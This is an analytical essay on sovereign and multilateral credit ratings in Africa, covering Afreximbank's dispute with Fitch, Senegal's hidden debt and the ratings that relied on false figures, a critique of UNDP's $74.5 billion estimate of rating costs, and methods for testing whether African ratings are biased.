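| Loans the bank itself calls non-performing | 2.33% | 2.33% |
| Ghana | not counted | 2.4% |
| South Sudan | not counted | 2.1% |
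| Zambia | not counted | 0.2% |
| Total | 2.33% | 7.03% |

The total is slightly below 7.1 per cent, presumably because of rounding. Accounts of the dispute often group Malawi with Ghana and Zambia, since the bank was resisting a restructuring there too, but Fitch's figure includes South Sudan and not Malawi.

The ratio would have been 4.6 per cent without Ghana or 4.9 per cent without South Sudan, both below Fitch's threshold. Zambia got much of the press coverage but made almost no difference to the ratio.

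Afreximbank follows IFRS 9, the international accounting standard for loans. According to APRM's *Critical Analysis of Afreximbank Ratings Split in 2025* (2025), the standard typically treats a loan as bad once payments are more than 90 days late, or sooner if there is objective evidence of serious distress. Fitch's threshold for a multilateral lender is six months, so judged by lateness alone, Fitch is more lenient.

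Afreximbank's ratio is lower because the bank also considers what it expects to recover. In its reply of 10 June, Afreximbank (2025) quoted Fitch's remark that the bank's approach "makes use of forward-looking information". APRM adds that treaties, collateral and guarantees protect many of the loans. Those protections reduce what the bank will lose on a late loan, but don't change how late it is.

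APRM went further than the bank in *Fitch's Downgrade of Afreximbank's Rating is Based on Flawed Loan Classification* (2025), published two days after the cut. It said that no formal default had occurred, that none of the three governments had repudiated its debt, and that Fitch had mistaken an invitation to discuss repayment for an intention to default. APRM also called it "legally incongruent" to classify a loan to a member state as non-performing when that state is a shareholder in the lender.

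The facts do not support this. Bright Simons, of the Accra think tank IMANI, set them out in Semafor's *Afreximbank downgrade raises questions about bank's strategy* (2025). South Sudan had defaulted, and Afreximbank had sued it in London. Zambia had told the IMF in 2022 that it had stopped paying the bank in 2021 and would not resume until the bank accepted a restructuring. Ghana had been just as firm. All three loans met the six-month test. Finance in Africa's *Zambia remains in default to Afreximbank, TDB as $583m debt talks stall* reports Zambia's finance minister as saying the country would stay in default on a combined $583 million owed to Afreximbank and the Trade and Development Bank, another African lender, until it reached a deal.

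George Elombi, who later became the bank's president, took a milder position than APRM. In Nairametrics' *Why Fitch's ratings on Afreximbank loans to African nations is a contradiction* (2025), he accepted that Fitch uses its own methodology. Fitch was right about whether the three governments were paying, and its test needed very little judgement. The bank did have an argument on the separate question of whether it would eventually get its money back.

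### The claim to be repaid first

That argument rests on preferred-creditor status. By custom, a government in financial trouble keeps paying the IMF and the World Bank, and its other lenders leave those two out of any restructuring. Because the two institutions rarely lose money, they can borrow cheaply and lend cheaply to countries that private banks avoid.

Afreximbank says its founding treaty gives it the same protection. The treaty, which member states have ratified, obliges them to honour their debts to the bank in full, and the African Union has reaffirmed the obligation several times. APRM points to a record of members paying the bank first when funds became available. If that record is as good as APRM believes, it is evidence about losses that a distant analyst might well undervalue. But APRM also recommends that African lenders publish their repayment records to counter market scepticism,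 which suggests investors have not been able to check them.

But a treaty among African states does not bind other lenders. If Ghana repays Afreximbank in full, there is less left for bondholders and for the governments of France or China, so those lenders have reason to resist. They can also point out that the bank has private shareholders and often lends on commercial terms. Simons notes that some of its lending to Ghana cost 6.875 percentage points over a benchmark dollar rate, while similar World Bank loans cost 1.09. Zambia's Treasury secretary, Felix Nkulukusa, told Reuters much the same, as Zambia Monitor reported: "It's not a concessional loan, it's a commercial loan."

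Preferred creditor status exists only as far as borrowers and rival lenders respect it. Rating agencies cannot grant it and can only guess whether others will respect it. According to Mutize, in allAfrica's *Flawed Credit Ratings in Africa* (2026), Fitch decided that Afreximbank was not a preferred creditor because the IMF said so. Mutize means this as a criticism, but the IMF's view carries weight in restructurings, so Fitch had reason to consider it.

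Moody's followed on 1 July 2025, cutting the bank from Baa1 to Baa2, one notch above Fitch's rating, because of its exposure to Ghana and Zambia. APRM and Finance in Africa's *Moody's downgrades Afreximbank on rising sovereign exposure risk* report the new outlook as stable, but the trade magazine GTR reports it as negative. Both Moody's and Fitch also deducted two notches because the bank operates mainly in Africa, which they consider a high-risk environment. That deduction seems to me a better target for APRM than the loan count, because an analyst has to choose its size.

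### The break with Fitch

In December 2025 Afreximbank and Ghana announced that they had settled their dispute over a $750 million loan from 2022 "to the satisfaction of both parties" (African Reviewer, *Afreximbank and Ghana settle $750m loan dispute*, 2025). They did not publish the terms. Bloomberg reported that the bank had accepted the terms other creditors set and was taking losses, according to GTR's *Afreximbank cuts ties with Fitch after ratings row*.

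On 23 January 2026 Afreximbank ended its contract with Fitch, saying that the rating no longer reflected "a good understanding" of the bank's founding agreement and mission (Afreximbank 2026). Five days later Fitch cut the bank to BB+, a speculative grade, and withdrew its ratings. Graphic Online's *Fitch withdraws Afreximbank ratings following downgrade tied to Ghana loan deal* reports that Fitch cited Ghana's restructuring and a reassessment of the bank's risks.

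Settling a bad loan led to a lower rating. If Bloomberg is right, the settlement also showed that the bank could be made to share in a restructuring. That weakens its claim on every other government that borrows from it, which matters more than one late loan.

On 11 June 2026 S&P rated Afreximbank for the first time in nearly 12 years, assigning it BBB+ with a stable outlook. S&P cited the bank's record of lending in downturns and the support of its shareholders. It did not count preferred-creditor status in the bank's favour, because almost 80 per cent of the bank's loans go to private companies (Reuters' *S&P restores Afreximbank's investment-grade rating* (2026)).

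The table shows the ratings as of 2026, taken from the list in *S&P Global Ratings assigns Afreximbank 'BBB+/A-2' investment grade rating* (2026).

| Agency | Rating | View of the claim to be repaid first |
|---|---|---|
| China Chengxin (CCXI) | AAA | Accepts it |
| GCR, the largest agency based in Africa | A | Accepts it |
| Japan Credit Rating Agency (JCR) | A- | Accepts it |
| S&P | BBB+ | Leaves it out |
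| Moody's | Baa2 (equal to BBB) | Doubts it |
| Fitch | BB+, withdrawn in January | Rejects it |

Mutize reads the three-notch gap between Fitch and S&P as a sign that Fitch misjudged the bank, and says that S&P sided with the Chinese and Japanese agencies. S&P's rating is only one notch below JCR's, but its reasoning is different, since the Asian agencies relied on a status that S&P ignored. Fitch's and S&P's ratings were also never in force at the same time, because Fitch withdrew its rating months before S&P published. When Fitch and Moody's were both rating the bank in the second half of 2025, their ratings were one notch apart.

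The Chinese AAA is not comparable with the other ratings either, because Chinese agencies normally rank borrowers against others in the Chinese market, where AAA is common. For example, S&P's New York office rates another African lender, the Africa Finance Corporation, at A, while S&P's Chinese subsidiary rates it AAA. Mutize, who cites this example, treats it as a disagreement, but the simpler explanation is that S&P is using two scales.

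Ghana's loan dispute with Afreximbank is over. Zambia owed the bank roughly $45 million in January 2026 and was in arbitration with it, though Nkulukusa hoped to settle outside arbitration (Zawya's *Zambia is hopeful of agreement on debt restructuring terms with Afreximbank*). By June the bank had not announced a resolution. Malawi's talks with its external commercial creditors were unresolved in February (World Bank, 2026).

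### What a local rater could change

GCR, an African agency, already rates Afreximbank. Moody's has owned all of GCR since July 2024, yet GCR still rates the bank three notches higher than Moody's does. In March 2026 it affirmed the A rating, citing "ongoing preferential creditor treatment" from the bank's shareholders (Afreximbank, *Gcr Affirms African Export-Import Bank's International Scale Ratings of a and A2*, 2026). A local rater can evidently reach a different view, even under foreign ownership. But GCR's opinion did not persuade Ghana's other creditors to exempt the bank, and no rating could have done so.

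The same goes for the Common Framework. A rater in Port Louis could decline to call Ethiopia's restructuring a default, but the country's bondholders would still receive less than they were promised. Investors would keep using the stricter definition because it tracks their losses, and they would mostly take a more lenient agency's ratings to mean something else.

A local rater could help with the judgements that surround the definition of default. In mid-2020 it could have pointed out that private lenders were unlikely to join the DSSI, and that a review of Senegal's rating was therefore unnecessary. In Afreximbank's case it could publish how often each member state has paid the bank ahead of its other creditors, how much collateral backs the late loans, and what the bank finally recovered from Ghana. Investors could use those figures to estimate losses themselves and to judge whether two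 notches is a reasonable penalty for lending in Africa. The rater would have to report bad news too, including South Sudan's default, and investors would doubt its honesty if Afreximbank were among its backers.

Whether investors in a particular market accept a rating can also matter more than how the agency defines default. In November 2024 Afreximbank used its JCR rating to raise 81.3 billion yen, about $530 million, in its first bond sale in Japan. Foreign borrowers in China use CCXI ratings in a similar way. In both countries, domestic investors with large pools of savings already trust the local agency's ratings.

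## Senegal's hidden debt: when the raters were too generous

Ghana's ministers complained that Moody's knew too little about their country. Moody's and S&P knew even less about Senegal's debt, and they rated the country higher as a result. From at least 2019 until early 2024, Senegal's finance ministry reported far less debt than the state had taken on, and the agencies based their ratings on those reports.

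Chatham House's *Why an African Credit Rating Agency isn't a good idea* (2025) puts the unreported liabilities at about $11 billion, a third of the country's GDP. Kessler's *What we learn from the new International Debt Statistics* (2025) quotes the head of the IMF's Senegal mission, who said he had "never seen a hidden debt of this magnitude" in Africa.

### How the debt came to light

Bassirou Diomaye Faye succeeded Macky Sall as president in April 2024 and ordered an audit of the public finances. The first results, released on 26 September, put debt at 83.7 per cent of GDP at the end of 2023, about ten points above the published figure, according to Bloomberg's *Senegal Pledges Swift Action on Budget Gap After Ratings Cut* (2024).

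Senegal's Court of Auditors, which checks the state's accounts, reported in February 2025 that the debt was larger than official figures showed. An IMF (2025) mission that reviewed the report gave the revised figure as 99.7 per cent of GDP, against an official 74.4 per cent. Later that year, the government raised the figure again, to 111.0 per cent, after Forvis Mazars, an international audit firm, reconciled its debt records (IMF 2025).

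Much of the hidden debt was owed to banks. SenePlus' *Scandales dans les comptes de l'État* reports that the auditors found 2,517 billion CFA francs of bank debt outside the budget, about 13.5 per cent of GDP. Parliament had authorised none of this debt, and finance ministers had often signed "comfort letters", which assure a bank that the state stands behind a loan. The auditors also recalculated the 2023 deficit at 12.3 per cent of GDP, compared with the 4.9 per cent the ministry had reported.

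Another large part of the hidden debt, about 40 per cent according to Kessler, came from foreign loans for public projects. The ministry had usually declared these loans when it signed them but left out some of the money as lenders paid it out.

Published figures for Senegal's public debt at the end of 2024 range from 119 to 132 per cent of GDP, mostly because they count different things. The lowest covers only central government. The finance ministry's debt bulletin of July 2026 also includes state companies and puts the figure at 128.6 per cent, according to BudgIT Senegal's *Senegal's Public Debt More Than Doubled in Five Years* (2026). The IMF's 132 per cent includes four percentage points of unpaid domestic bills (Africanews' *IMF mission to Senegal ends without new lending programme* (2025)).

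### Ratings in the hidden years

Kessler compared editions of the World Bank's debt database from before and after the corrections. The difference between them is the foreign borrowing that Senegal failed to report each year.

| Year | Foreign loans received but not reported | Moody's | S&P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1 billion | Ba3 | B+ |
| 2019 to 2021 | $0.4 to $0.5 billion a year | Ba3 | B+ |
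| 2022 | $0.8 billion | Ba3 | B+ |
| 2023 | $2 billion | Ba3 | B+ |

Moody's kept Senegal three notches below investment grade throughout, and S&P kept it four notches below. By the end of 2023, Senegal had $5.5 billion in unreported foreign debt, about a quarter of its true foreign debt. It also had unreported domestic bank loans.

Moody's later downgrades give a rough idea of how it would have rated Senegal with correct data. Between 2024 and 2025, the firm saw successive estimates of Senegal's debt at the end of 2023 and cut the rating after each one.

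| Estimate of debt at the end of 2023 | Share of GDP | Moody's next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sall government | 73.6%, later 74.4% | Ba3 |
| New government's audit, September 2024 | 83.7% | B1, October 2024 |
| Court of Auditors, February 2025 | 99.7% | B3, February 2025 |
| Forvis Mazars reconciliation, August 2025 | 111.0% | Caa1, October 2025 |

Moody's cut Senegal's rating by one notch for the first ten points of extra debt, two more for the next sixteen and another for the last eleven. These steps overstate the effect of the debt alone, because by then the IMF had frozen its lending and Senegal was relying on expensive short-term loans, both as a result of the disclosure. Debt also affects African ratings less than people tend to assume. *Tracing the Drivers of SSA's Low Sovereign Credit Ratings* (Lysenko, 2025) found that income per head and the quality of institutions weigh most at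 S&P.

Moody's would probably have rated Senegal two or three notches lower at the end of 2023, at B2 or B3, if the government's accounts had been honest. S&P's rating was already lower, so it had less far to fall. In July 2025, when S&P put debt at 118 per cent of GDP, it still rated the country B-, two notches below its old rating.

The error was smaller before 2023. ic.africa's *Senegal's Court of Auditors Report reveal worse fiscal shape in 2019–2023* (2025) gives the average understatement of debt over those five years as 16.2 points of GDP. Excluding 2023, when the gap was 25.3 points, the average is about 14. Judging by Moody's later behaviour, an error of that size would justify a rating one notch lower, perhaps two.

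The generous ratings probably saved Senegal little, if upgrades within speculative grade have no measurable effect on spreads. The false debt figure did more to lower its borrowing costs, because investors relied on it too. Investors in Ghana's debt sold months before the agencies acted, but in Senegal they started selling about a week before Moody's first cut, when the government announced its audit findings. The dollar bond due in 2033 traded at 84.97 cents on the dollar just after that cut (Bloomberg's *Senegal Eurobonds Extend Losses After Moody's Ratings Cut* (2024)). It fell to 79.95 cents on the day of the Court's report, according to *Senegal's Court of Auditors Confirms Hugely Misreported Debt and Deficit Figures*.

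### The ministry's objections

The new government responded calmly to the first downgrade, when S&P cut Senegal's rating to B- in July 2025. The Ministry of Finance and Budget (2025) took note of the decision, reaffirmed its commitment to transparency and promised to cut the deficit.

By October 2025 the ministry's tone had changed. It called Moody's cut to Caa1 "subjective and biased" and asked for "more rigour, objectivity and responsibility" (Hürriyet Daily News' *Senegal lashes out at Moody's credit downgrade*). Financial Afrik's opinion piece *Repenser le risque souverain du Sénégal pour une lucidité méthodologique* (2025) made a more careful complaint. It accepted that an agency may downgrade a country once for correcting its accounts, but objected to a second downgrade for the same correction without a new fact of similar size.

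That complaint doesn't fit the October cut well. Since February the estimate of the 2023 debt had risen by another eleven points. By the end of September Senegal had also raised 8 per cent of GDP from treasury bills and bonds at high interest rates, and Moody's expected interest to take 27 per cent of public revenue (BudgIT Senegal (2025)). If anything, Moody's was still too hopeful, since it thought the IMF might step in by mid-2026 without a debt restructuring.

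A fairer complaint is that Sall's government concealed its borrowing and kept a Ba3 rating, while Faye's government disclosed it and received five downgrades from Moody's. This gives other governments with hidden debt a reason to keep it hidden. The remedy would be to catch false accounts while the government that wrote them is still in office. Sparing Senegal the downgrades would not have fixed the problem, because lenders need to know the risk of default whoever caused it.

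### Where the debt stands

On 1 September 2026 the IMF and Senegal announced a staff-level agreement on a $2.2 billion loan, and the government said it would seek relief from its creditors. All of Senegal's bonds fell below half their face value (Reuters, *Senegal agrees to restore debt sustainability in return for IMF programme*, 2026).

The government wants to use an "enhanced" version of the G20's Common Framework, with parallel talks to save time. According to the Ministry of Finance and Budget's *Senegal takes a decisive step in its active debt management strategy* (2026), the plan excludes debts in CFA francs to protect the regional market. The losses would therefore fall on foreign lenders. Multilateral institutions hold about 40 per cent of the foreign debt and normally expect full repayment, although Afreximbank, one of Senegal's lenders, has already had to fight for this in Ghana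 and Zambia.

The agencies now treat a Senegalese default as almost certain. Moody's moved its rating to Caa2 on 28 August. In September, S&P cut its foreign-currency rating from CCC+ to CC and called a distressed exchange or default "extremely likely" (*S&P Downgrades Senegal's Credit Rating* (2026)). Moody's followed with Ca on 29 October (The Rio Times' *Moody's Cuts Senegal to Ca on Bond Losses* (2026)), expecting private creditors to lose more than it had first thought.

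The government's timetable had the IMF's board voting on the loan in November, but the board had not approved it by 1 December. Sane (2026), in *Traitement de la dette sénégalaise*, reports that President Faye considers the IMF's conditions essentially met, but the National Assembly rejected the revised 2026 budget and he had to enact it by decree. The government still hopes for agreements in principle with official lenders and bondholders in December. Mouhamadou Dia, a financial expert Sane interviewed, said that a deal with all creditors by then would be faster than any before it under the G20 process.

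### Why the agencies believed the figures

Rating agencies do not audit governments. Their analysts can question officials and compare sets of statistics, but they have no right to see a treasury's bank accounts or its ministers' letters, so the accuracy of a rating depends on the data the borrower supplies. In October 2024, Moody's acknowledged "significant past gaps in the accuracy of government accounts" in Senegal. It had based its Ba3 rating on those accounts.

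The IMF and the World Bank take much of their debt data from the debtor, so the IMF figure that seemed to give the rating agencies independent confirmation of Senegal's debt came from the ministry itself. In June 2023, when official debt stood at 74.4 per cent of GDP, the IMF approved a programme of about $1.8 billion, and markets kept lending (Fall, in *Senegal, Benin, Ivory Coast*).

The IMF had far more leverage than any rater because it could withhold money, and it had been running programmes in Senegal since 2019. Yet it apparently missed the borrowing, as the Bretton Woods Project's *Senegal's hidden debt sparks questions about IMF's oversight* (2025) points out. The Fund also had not looked closely at the country's statistics for a long time. Its review of Senegal's data quality, *Rapport sur l'observation des normes et codes* (2026), updates an assessment from 2002.

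Some warning signs were public. Kessler shows that the loans Senegal signed between 2018 and 2023 totalled 84 per cent of GDP, the third-highest figure in the developing world, while the borrowing it reported totalled 51 per cent. Outside fragile states, the two figures should normally be fairly close. An analyst could have found the gap with a spreadsheet, and although Kessler grants that it proved nothing, it could have prompted questions.

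Mutize's point about distant analysts and pessimistic assumptions is plausible when data are late or missing, because analysts then have to assume something. But Senegal's debt figures looked complete even though they were wrong, and the gap Kessler found appeared only when someone compared the loans signed with the borrowing reported. Unaware of the gap, the raters were too generous to the country for years, and investors made the same mistake because they depended on the same accounts.

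### Would an African agency have found the debt sooner?

A rater based in Africa might have found part of the hidden debt. Among multilateral lenders, the largest unreported payments came from the Islamic Development Bank, Afreximbank and the West African Development Bank. Ivorian banks were among the private lenders. An analyst in Dakar or Abidjan would have been more likely than one in London or Paris to hear about a comfort letter from a banker who held one. The press had reported a $430 million Afreximbank loan in 2023.

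Rumours about one loan would not have been enough for a rating agency to calculate Senegal's debt ratio. Forvis Mazars could reconcile the debt because the new government wanted the truth and opened its books. An agency would have needed lenders' own records of what they had paid out, a list of state accounts held outside the Treasury, and every guarantee or comfort letter a minister had signed. Banks would not normally hand these over without the borrower's consent. Even official lenders' checks can miss debt. Kessler found about $500 million of undercounted French loans, although the World Bank and G7 governments had compared their records with borrowers' in 2023 and found only small discrepancies.

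Publishing would have been harder still. If an African agency had learned of the bank loans in 2022, Sall's government would have seen the draft announcement and, under the Big Three's procedures, could have asked the agency to remove confidential information. The agency could still have lowered the rating or withdrawn it, but it would have had to defend a downgrade that contradicted the IMF's figures without showing its evidence. The African Peer Review Mechanism has attacked foreign agencies for downgrades it called speculative, even though they were much better supported than this one would have been. Chatham House expects an African agency to be more optimistic than the Big Three, whose ratings of Senegal were already too optimistic.

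Senegal's Court of Auditors had national staff and a public mandate that no rater has, yet it did not publish its report on the hidden borrowing until February 2025, almost a year after the election. A rating agency that answers to African governments would have had weaker powers than the court and more reason to wait.

A clause in the rating contract would have helped. An agency could refuse to rate a government unless the contract lets it write to every lender and publish any mismatch with the government's figures. Either an African agency or Moody's could adopt this rule, but under the issuer-pays model a government with debts to hide can hire a firm that doesn't require it.

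## The UNDP estimate that ratings cost Africa $74.5 billion

The best-known estimate of what ratings cost Africa is $74.5 billion, from *Reducing the Cost of Finance for Africa* (Assa and Gevorkyan, 2023), a report that UNDP's Africa bureau published in April 2023. The report counts Senegal among the losers, at almost $2 billion, despite the country's hidden debt.

Presidents, bankers and journalists have quoted the figure ever since, usually as the cost of biased ratings. The report's tables estimate only what 21 African governments would gain if each were rated one notch higher, and most of that gain is new debt.

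### The benchmark

Assa and Gevorkyan judged whether ratings were too low by comparing them with the scores that Trading Economics, a data provider, gives countries on a scale from 0 to 100, with 100 the safest. They chose these scores because, by their account, a forward-looking economic model produces them without any analyst's discretion.

The UNDP estimate matches each step on the agencies' scales to a band of five points. AAA covers 96 to 100, AA+ covers 91 to 95, and so on down. A country whose score lies above the band for its rating counts as underrated, and the gap is the top of the band minus the score. A country whose score lies below the band counts as overrated, and the gap is the bottom of the band minus the score. A score inside the band gives a gap of zero. For example, a country with an AA+ rating and a score of 97 is underrated by two points (95 − 97 = −2). With a score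 of 88, it would be overrated by three (91 − 88 = 3).

In August 2022 Botswana had a score of 67. S&P rated it BBB+, which covers scores of 61 to 65, so S&P underrated it by two points. Moody's rated it A3, which covers 66 to 70, so Moody's did not underrate it.

### From one notch to a sum of money

Assa and Gevorkyan then used two regressions to work out what a notch is worth. These estimate how one quantity changes with another across many countries while holding certain other factors constant. They converted the ratings to numbers, with AAA as 21, A- as 15 and BBB+ as 14.

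The first regression covers the domestic-currency bonds of 53 countries, from Switzerland to Zambia. With the published coefficients, it reads:

yield = 37.75 − 2.35 × ln(income per head) − 0.64 × rating

If two countries have the same income per head, the one rated a notch higher therefore has a yield about 0.64 percentage points lower. The second regression relates a government's outstanding debt to the size of its economy and its rating. In the tables, a rating one notch higher is associated with 6.6 per cent more domestic debt.

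The UNDP uses Botswana as its worked example. The first equation predicts a yield of 5.8 per cent at BBB+ and 5.2 per cent at A-, which is about 11 per cent lower. Botswana's bonds actually yielded 7 per cent, so the UNDP reduced that by 11 per cent to get 6.2 per cent. It valued the lower yield at $72 million on $1.55 billion of bonds with an average of seven and a half years left to run. It also estimated that Botswana could have borrowed another $103 million, or 6.6 per cent of the $1.55 billion.

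The estimated $72 million saving for Botswana matches the rise in the market price of its existing bonds if their yield fell from 7 to 6.2 per cent. The same calculation reproduces the figures for Egypt, South Africa and Angola almost exactly. Multiplying the fall in yield by the debt and the years remaining would give about $90 million for Botswana. The market-price method is a reasonable way to value a lower yield, because it gives less weight to savings many years away. But the coupons on bonds already sold are fixed, so if Botswana's rating rose, the gain on those bonds would go to the investors holding them. The government would save only as it replaced old bonds with cheaper new ones.

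### Adding up the tables

| | Countries | Interest saved over the bonds' lives | Extra borrowing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic-currency bonds | 13 | $14.2 billion | $30.9 billion | $45.1 billion |
| Eurobonds | 16 | $13.8 billion | $15.5 billion | $29.3 billion |
| Both | 21 | $28.1 billion | $46.4 billion | $74.5 billion |

Eight countries appear in both of the first two rows, which is why the last row has 21.

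The report's text wrongly says that the 16 Eurobond issuers could save nearly $46 billion in interest. The table beside it gives $13.8 billion, and UNDP's *Lowering the Cost of Borrowing in Africa* (2023), a shorter brief on the same study, corrects the figure to nearly $14 billion. The brief also gives the interest that could be saved each year, $2.2 billion on domestic bonds and $933 million on Eurobonds, which adds up to about $3.1 billion for all 21 countries. Brookings' *Making Africa’s credit ratings more objective* (2024) splits the total into more than $24 billion of interest and more than $46 billion of forgone lending, but these add up to about $5 billion less than the $75 billion it later quotes.

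Unlike interest savings, extra borrowing has to be repaid. If the 21 governments borrowed the whole $46.4 billion at the lower yields in the tables, they would pay about $5.3 billion a year in interest on the new debt, enough to cancel the saving on the old debt. They would still gain if they spent the money on projects that earned more than the loans cost, but some would not have had the chance. The tables, which use Eurobond data from 14 November 2022, include another $1.1 billion of Eurobond sales by Ghana, which stopped paying its existing Eurobonds five weeks later.

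The extra borrowing is also the least certain part of the estimate. The $46.4 billion comes from applying the same two percentages to every country, 6.6 per cent to $466 billion of existing domestic bonds and 7.8 per cent to $199 billion of existing Eurobonds. The coefficient behind the 6.6 per cent is 0.06, with a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.03, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no extra domestic borrowing to about $60 billion.

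The annex adds to the doubt because its coefficients don't match the tables. It prints the 0.06 with a minus sign, which would mean that better-rated governments have less debt outstanding. This is probably a misprint, because the text and tables both assume the opposite. For Eurobonds, the annex gives a coefficient of 0.13, which implies about 14 per cent more debt per notch, while the table gives 7.8 per cent. Assa and Gevorkyan mention an extra control for richer countries that the annex leaves out, so they may have used a different version of the regression from the one they printed. The printed version explains only 13 per cent of the differences in Eurobond debt between countries.

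### A notch for everyone

Assa and Gevorkyan measured how far each country's rating was from its Trading Economics score. But they based the $74.5 billion estimate on raising every country's rating by one notch, regardless of that gap.

The gap was zero at all three agencies for Angola, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Morocco. The annex lists Benin as overrated by two points at all three, although its score of 33 is in the B+ band and the formula should give zero. With either figure for Benin, the benchmark gives no reason to raise any of the five countries' ratings, and together these countries account for $12.7 billion of the total.

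Egypt and South Africa matter far more because they have the most debt. They account for $43.7 billion, or 59 per cent of the total. For each country, the annex shows two agencies' ratings as one point too low and the third's as four points too high. A notch is five points wide, so the benchmark could justify raising either country's rating by at most a fifth of a notch.

Only four countries, Mauritius, Tanzania, Tunisia and Zambia, had every rating in the comparison at least a full notch below the benchmark. They account for $3.4 billion.

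### What the scores measure

Assa and Gevorkyan concede that the scores "do not necessarily represent the most accurate assessment of sovereign default risk". Chatham House's main criticism was that default risk is what the agencies try to estimate, so comparing their ratings with something else comes close to "comparing apples with pears".

Zambia, for example, defaulted in November 2020, but its Trading Economics score was still 30, the equivalent of a B rating, in August 2022. The annex therefore lists Zambia, which was in default at the time, as the most underrated country on the continent, by 20 points.

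The scores also do not look independent of the agencies, a weakness the criticism has missed. Nigeria had B- from S&P, B2 from Moody's and B from Fitch, which convert to 25, 30 and 30 on the Trading Economics scale. The average is 28.3, and Nigeria's score was 28. Botswana's two ratings average 67.5, and its score was 67. Of the 31 African countries with a score, 17 have the average of their agency ratings, rounded down. Several others match an outdated average. Mauritius, for example, scored 60, the equivalent of the Baa2 that Moody's had given it until 29 July 2022, about three weeks before the data were collected.

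A model that used only growth, debt and inflation would be unlikely to match the average of the ratings so often, though Trading Economics may do more than average them.

If the scores are mostly averages, they can show where the three agencies disagree but not a bias they all share, because shared harshness would pull the average down too. Whenever three ratings differ, at least one is above their average and at least one is below, so the comparison gives no evidence for or against bias. UNDP's brief nevertheless treats it as a sign of randomness that one agency underrates a country while another overrates it, and calls the gaps "non-systematic".

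The report includes a second benchmark, from the firm CountryRisk.io, which also works from public data without analysts' judgement. It put South Africa in investment grade, higher than any of the Big Three did, and Egypt in a lower category than all three did. By that standard, the agencies were too harsh on South Africa and too generous to Egypt. These two countries dominate the total, and Egypt accounts for $20.3 billion of it.

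### What else moves a yield

The regressions would overstate the value of a notch even with a perfect benchmark. Inflation, debt and politics affect both ratings and yields, but the yield regression for domestic bonds controls only for income per head, so it must attribute some of their effect to the rating. Ghana's domestic bonds, for example, yielded 35 per cent in the data, in a year when inflation reached 54 per cent. A higher rating from S&P would not have brought inflation down, and few lenders in cedis would have accepted a much lower yield.

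The report also compares Botswana with the Philippines and Thailand. S&P rated all three BBB+, but their bonds yielded 7.0, 3.9 and 1.7 per cent respectively. Assa and Gevorkyan take this as a sign that Botswana could borrow more cheaply. But the S&P rating can't explain why Botswana paid so much more, because all three countries had the same one. Moody's also already rated Botswana A3, which is equivalent to the A- that the exercise gives it.

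Assa and Gevorkyan say they were looking for the general direction of these relationships and did not mean to build a full model of yields. This describes their work fairly, but it is hard to reconcile with a total given to the nearest half billion dollars.

### How the figure travelled

The report's abstract contrasts its findings with "the usual focus on bias or procyclicality" and attributes the mismatches mainly to the agencies' methods. UNDP's brief describes the gaps as "not necessarily driven by bias". TRT Afrika's *How African countries lose out in subjective credit ratings* reported that the study had ruled bias out, which a comparison with these scores could not do.

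Within days, UNDP itself began describing the figure imprecisely. Its press release, *More Objective Credit Ratings Could Save Billions for African Countries' Development* (2023), said countries "could save up to US$74.5 billion", which counts $46 billion of new debt as savings.

By 2025, some African leaders were describing the sum as the cost of bias. At the African Union summit that February, President William Ruto of Kenya cited $75 billion in opportunities lost to bias, according to Mwakilishi's *Ruto Slams 'Unfair' Credit Ratings for Africa* (2025). USAfrica attributed the same sum to "biased credit ratings" and quoted Ruto as saying that the agencies had "deliberately failed Africa". Samaila Zubairu, president of the Africa Finance Corporation, spoke of a "$75bn prejudice premium" that Africa pays every year (Africa Briefing).

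Zubairu's "every year" is the larger mistake, and it has spread widely. Nairametrics (2025) reported an annual loss of $74.5 billion, citing estimates shared at a conference that UNDP helped to organise. Tegha (2026), in a policy brief for the G20's network of think tanks, keeps UNDP's careful word "subjectivities" but also treats the sum as annual. A loss of $75 billion a year would exceed all the interest that the 21 governments pay on these bonds each year, roughly $60 billion at the coupon rates in the tables. The study's own annual figure for excess interest is about one twenty-fourth as large.

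UNDP's Raymond Gilpin has stayed closer to the study. In TRT Afrika's *Africa's debt*, he blames subjectivity in the method and links much of that subjectivity to gaps in countries' data, though he gives the number of countries as 19.

The politicians' reading has some basis in the abstract, which plays down bias but also offers estimates of savings "due to underrating". A reader who sees that African governments are underrated and have lost $74.5 billion will probably conclude that somebody has treated them unfairly. In October 2026 The Irish Times' *African countries look beyond big credit* (2026) reported that leaders hoped the new African agency would save them tens of billions of dollars in interest. At $3.1 billion a year, saving even $20 billion would take more than six years, and investors would have to treat every one of the 21 governments as if it were rated a full notch higher.

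### A price for one notch

The best defence of the study is that it shows how much a single notch is worth, which doesn't require the benchmark. A finance minister can look up what one more notch might bring and compare it with the cost of earning it. Botswana's $72 million comes to between $9 million and $10 million a year, enough to pay for many statisticians and a ratings adviser. UNDP has acted on a similar reading. According to Brookings, it started a project in the last quarter of 2023 to send experts and former rating analysts to help African governments through the rating process.

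By the same calculation, a rating one notch too high saves a government money, as Senegal's generous ratings may have done.

Even as estimates of what a higher rating would save, the tables are doubtful for most of the countries in them, because they apply the same regression at every level of the scale. Jaramillo and Tejada's IMF study found no measurable gain from an upgrade that leaves a government below investment grade. Of the 16 governments in the Eurobond table, only Morocco was one notch below investment grade. The other 15 account for $13.2 billion of the $13.8 billion in Eurobond interest.

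## Statistical tests of whether African ratings are too low

UNDP's $74.5 billion estimate measures the value of higher ratings but does not show that African governments had earned them. Economists have looked for bias more directly, mostly in two ways.

In a like-for-like test, researchers collect the facts that should decide a rating, such as income per head, debt and inflation, for many countries. They estimate how the agencies usually turn those facts into a rating, then check whether African governments get lower ratings than this pattern predicts. In a default test, they group governments by rating and count how many in each group stop paying their debts. If African governments rated B default less often than other governments rated B, the agencies have rated them too low.

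In a paper for France's public development agency, *Sovereign Credit Ratings in Developing Countries*, Loussouarn and Vasse (2025) count a deviation as bias only if it is subjective, systematic and wrong. A like-for-like test can find a systematic difference but can't establish that it is a mistake. Default tests can identify mistakes, though not why the agencies made them.

### How each test can mislead

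The figures in this table are invented.

| | African governments rated B | Other governments rated B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of governments | 20 | 40 |
| Income per head | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Governance score from outside experts | 30 out of 100 | 30 out of 100 |
| Defaults within five years | 2 | 8 |
| Default rate | 10% | 20% |

A like-for-like test would find no bias here, because the two groups have the same income, governance score and rating. But suppose the experts know little about Africa and a fair score would be 45. The African governments would then deserve better than B, and the test would miss this because the error is already in the score. A test can also find bias where there is none if it leaves out a relevant fact. If the African governments owed far more of their debt in dollars, the agencies would be right to rate them lower, but a test that left this out would show bias.

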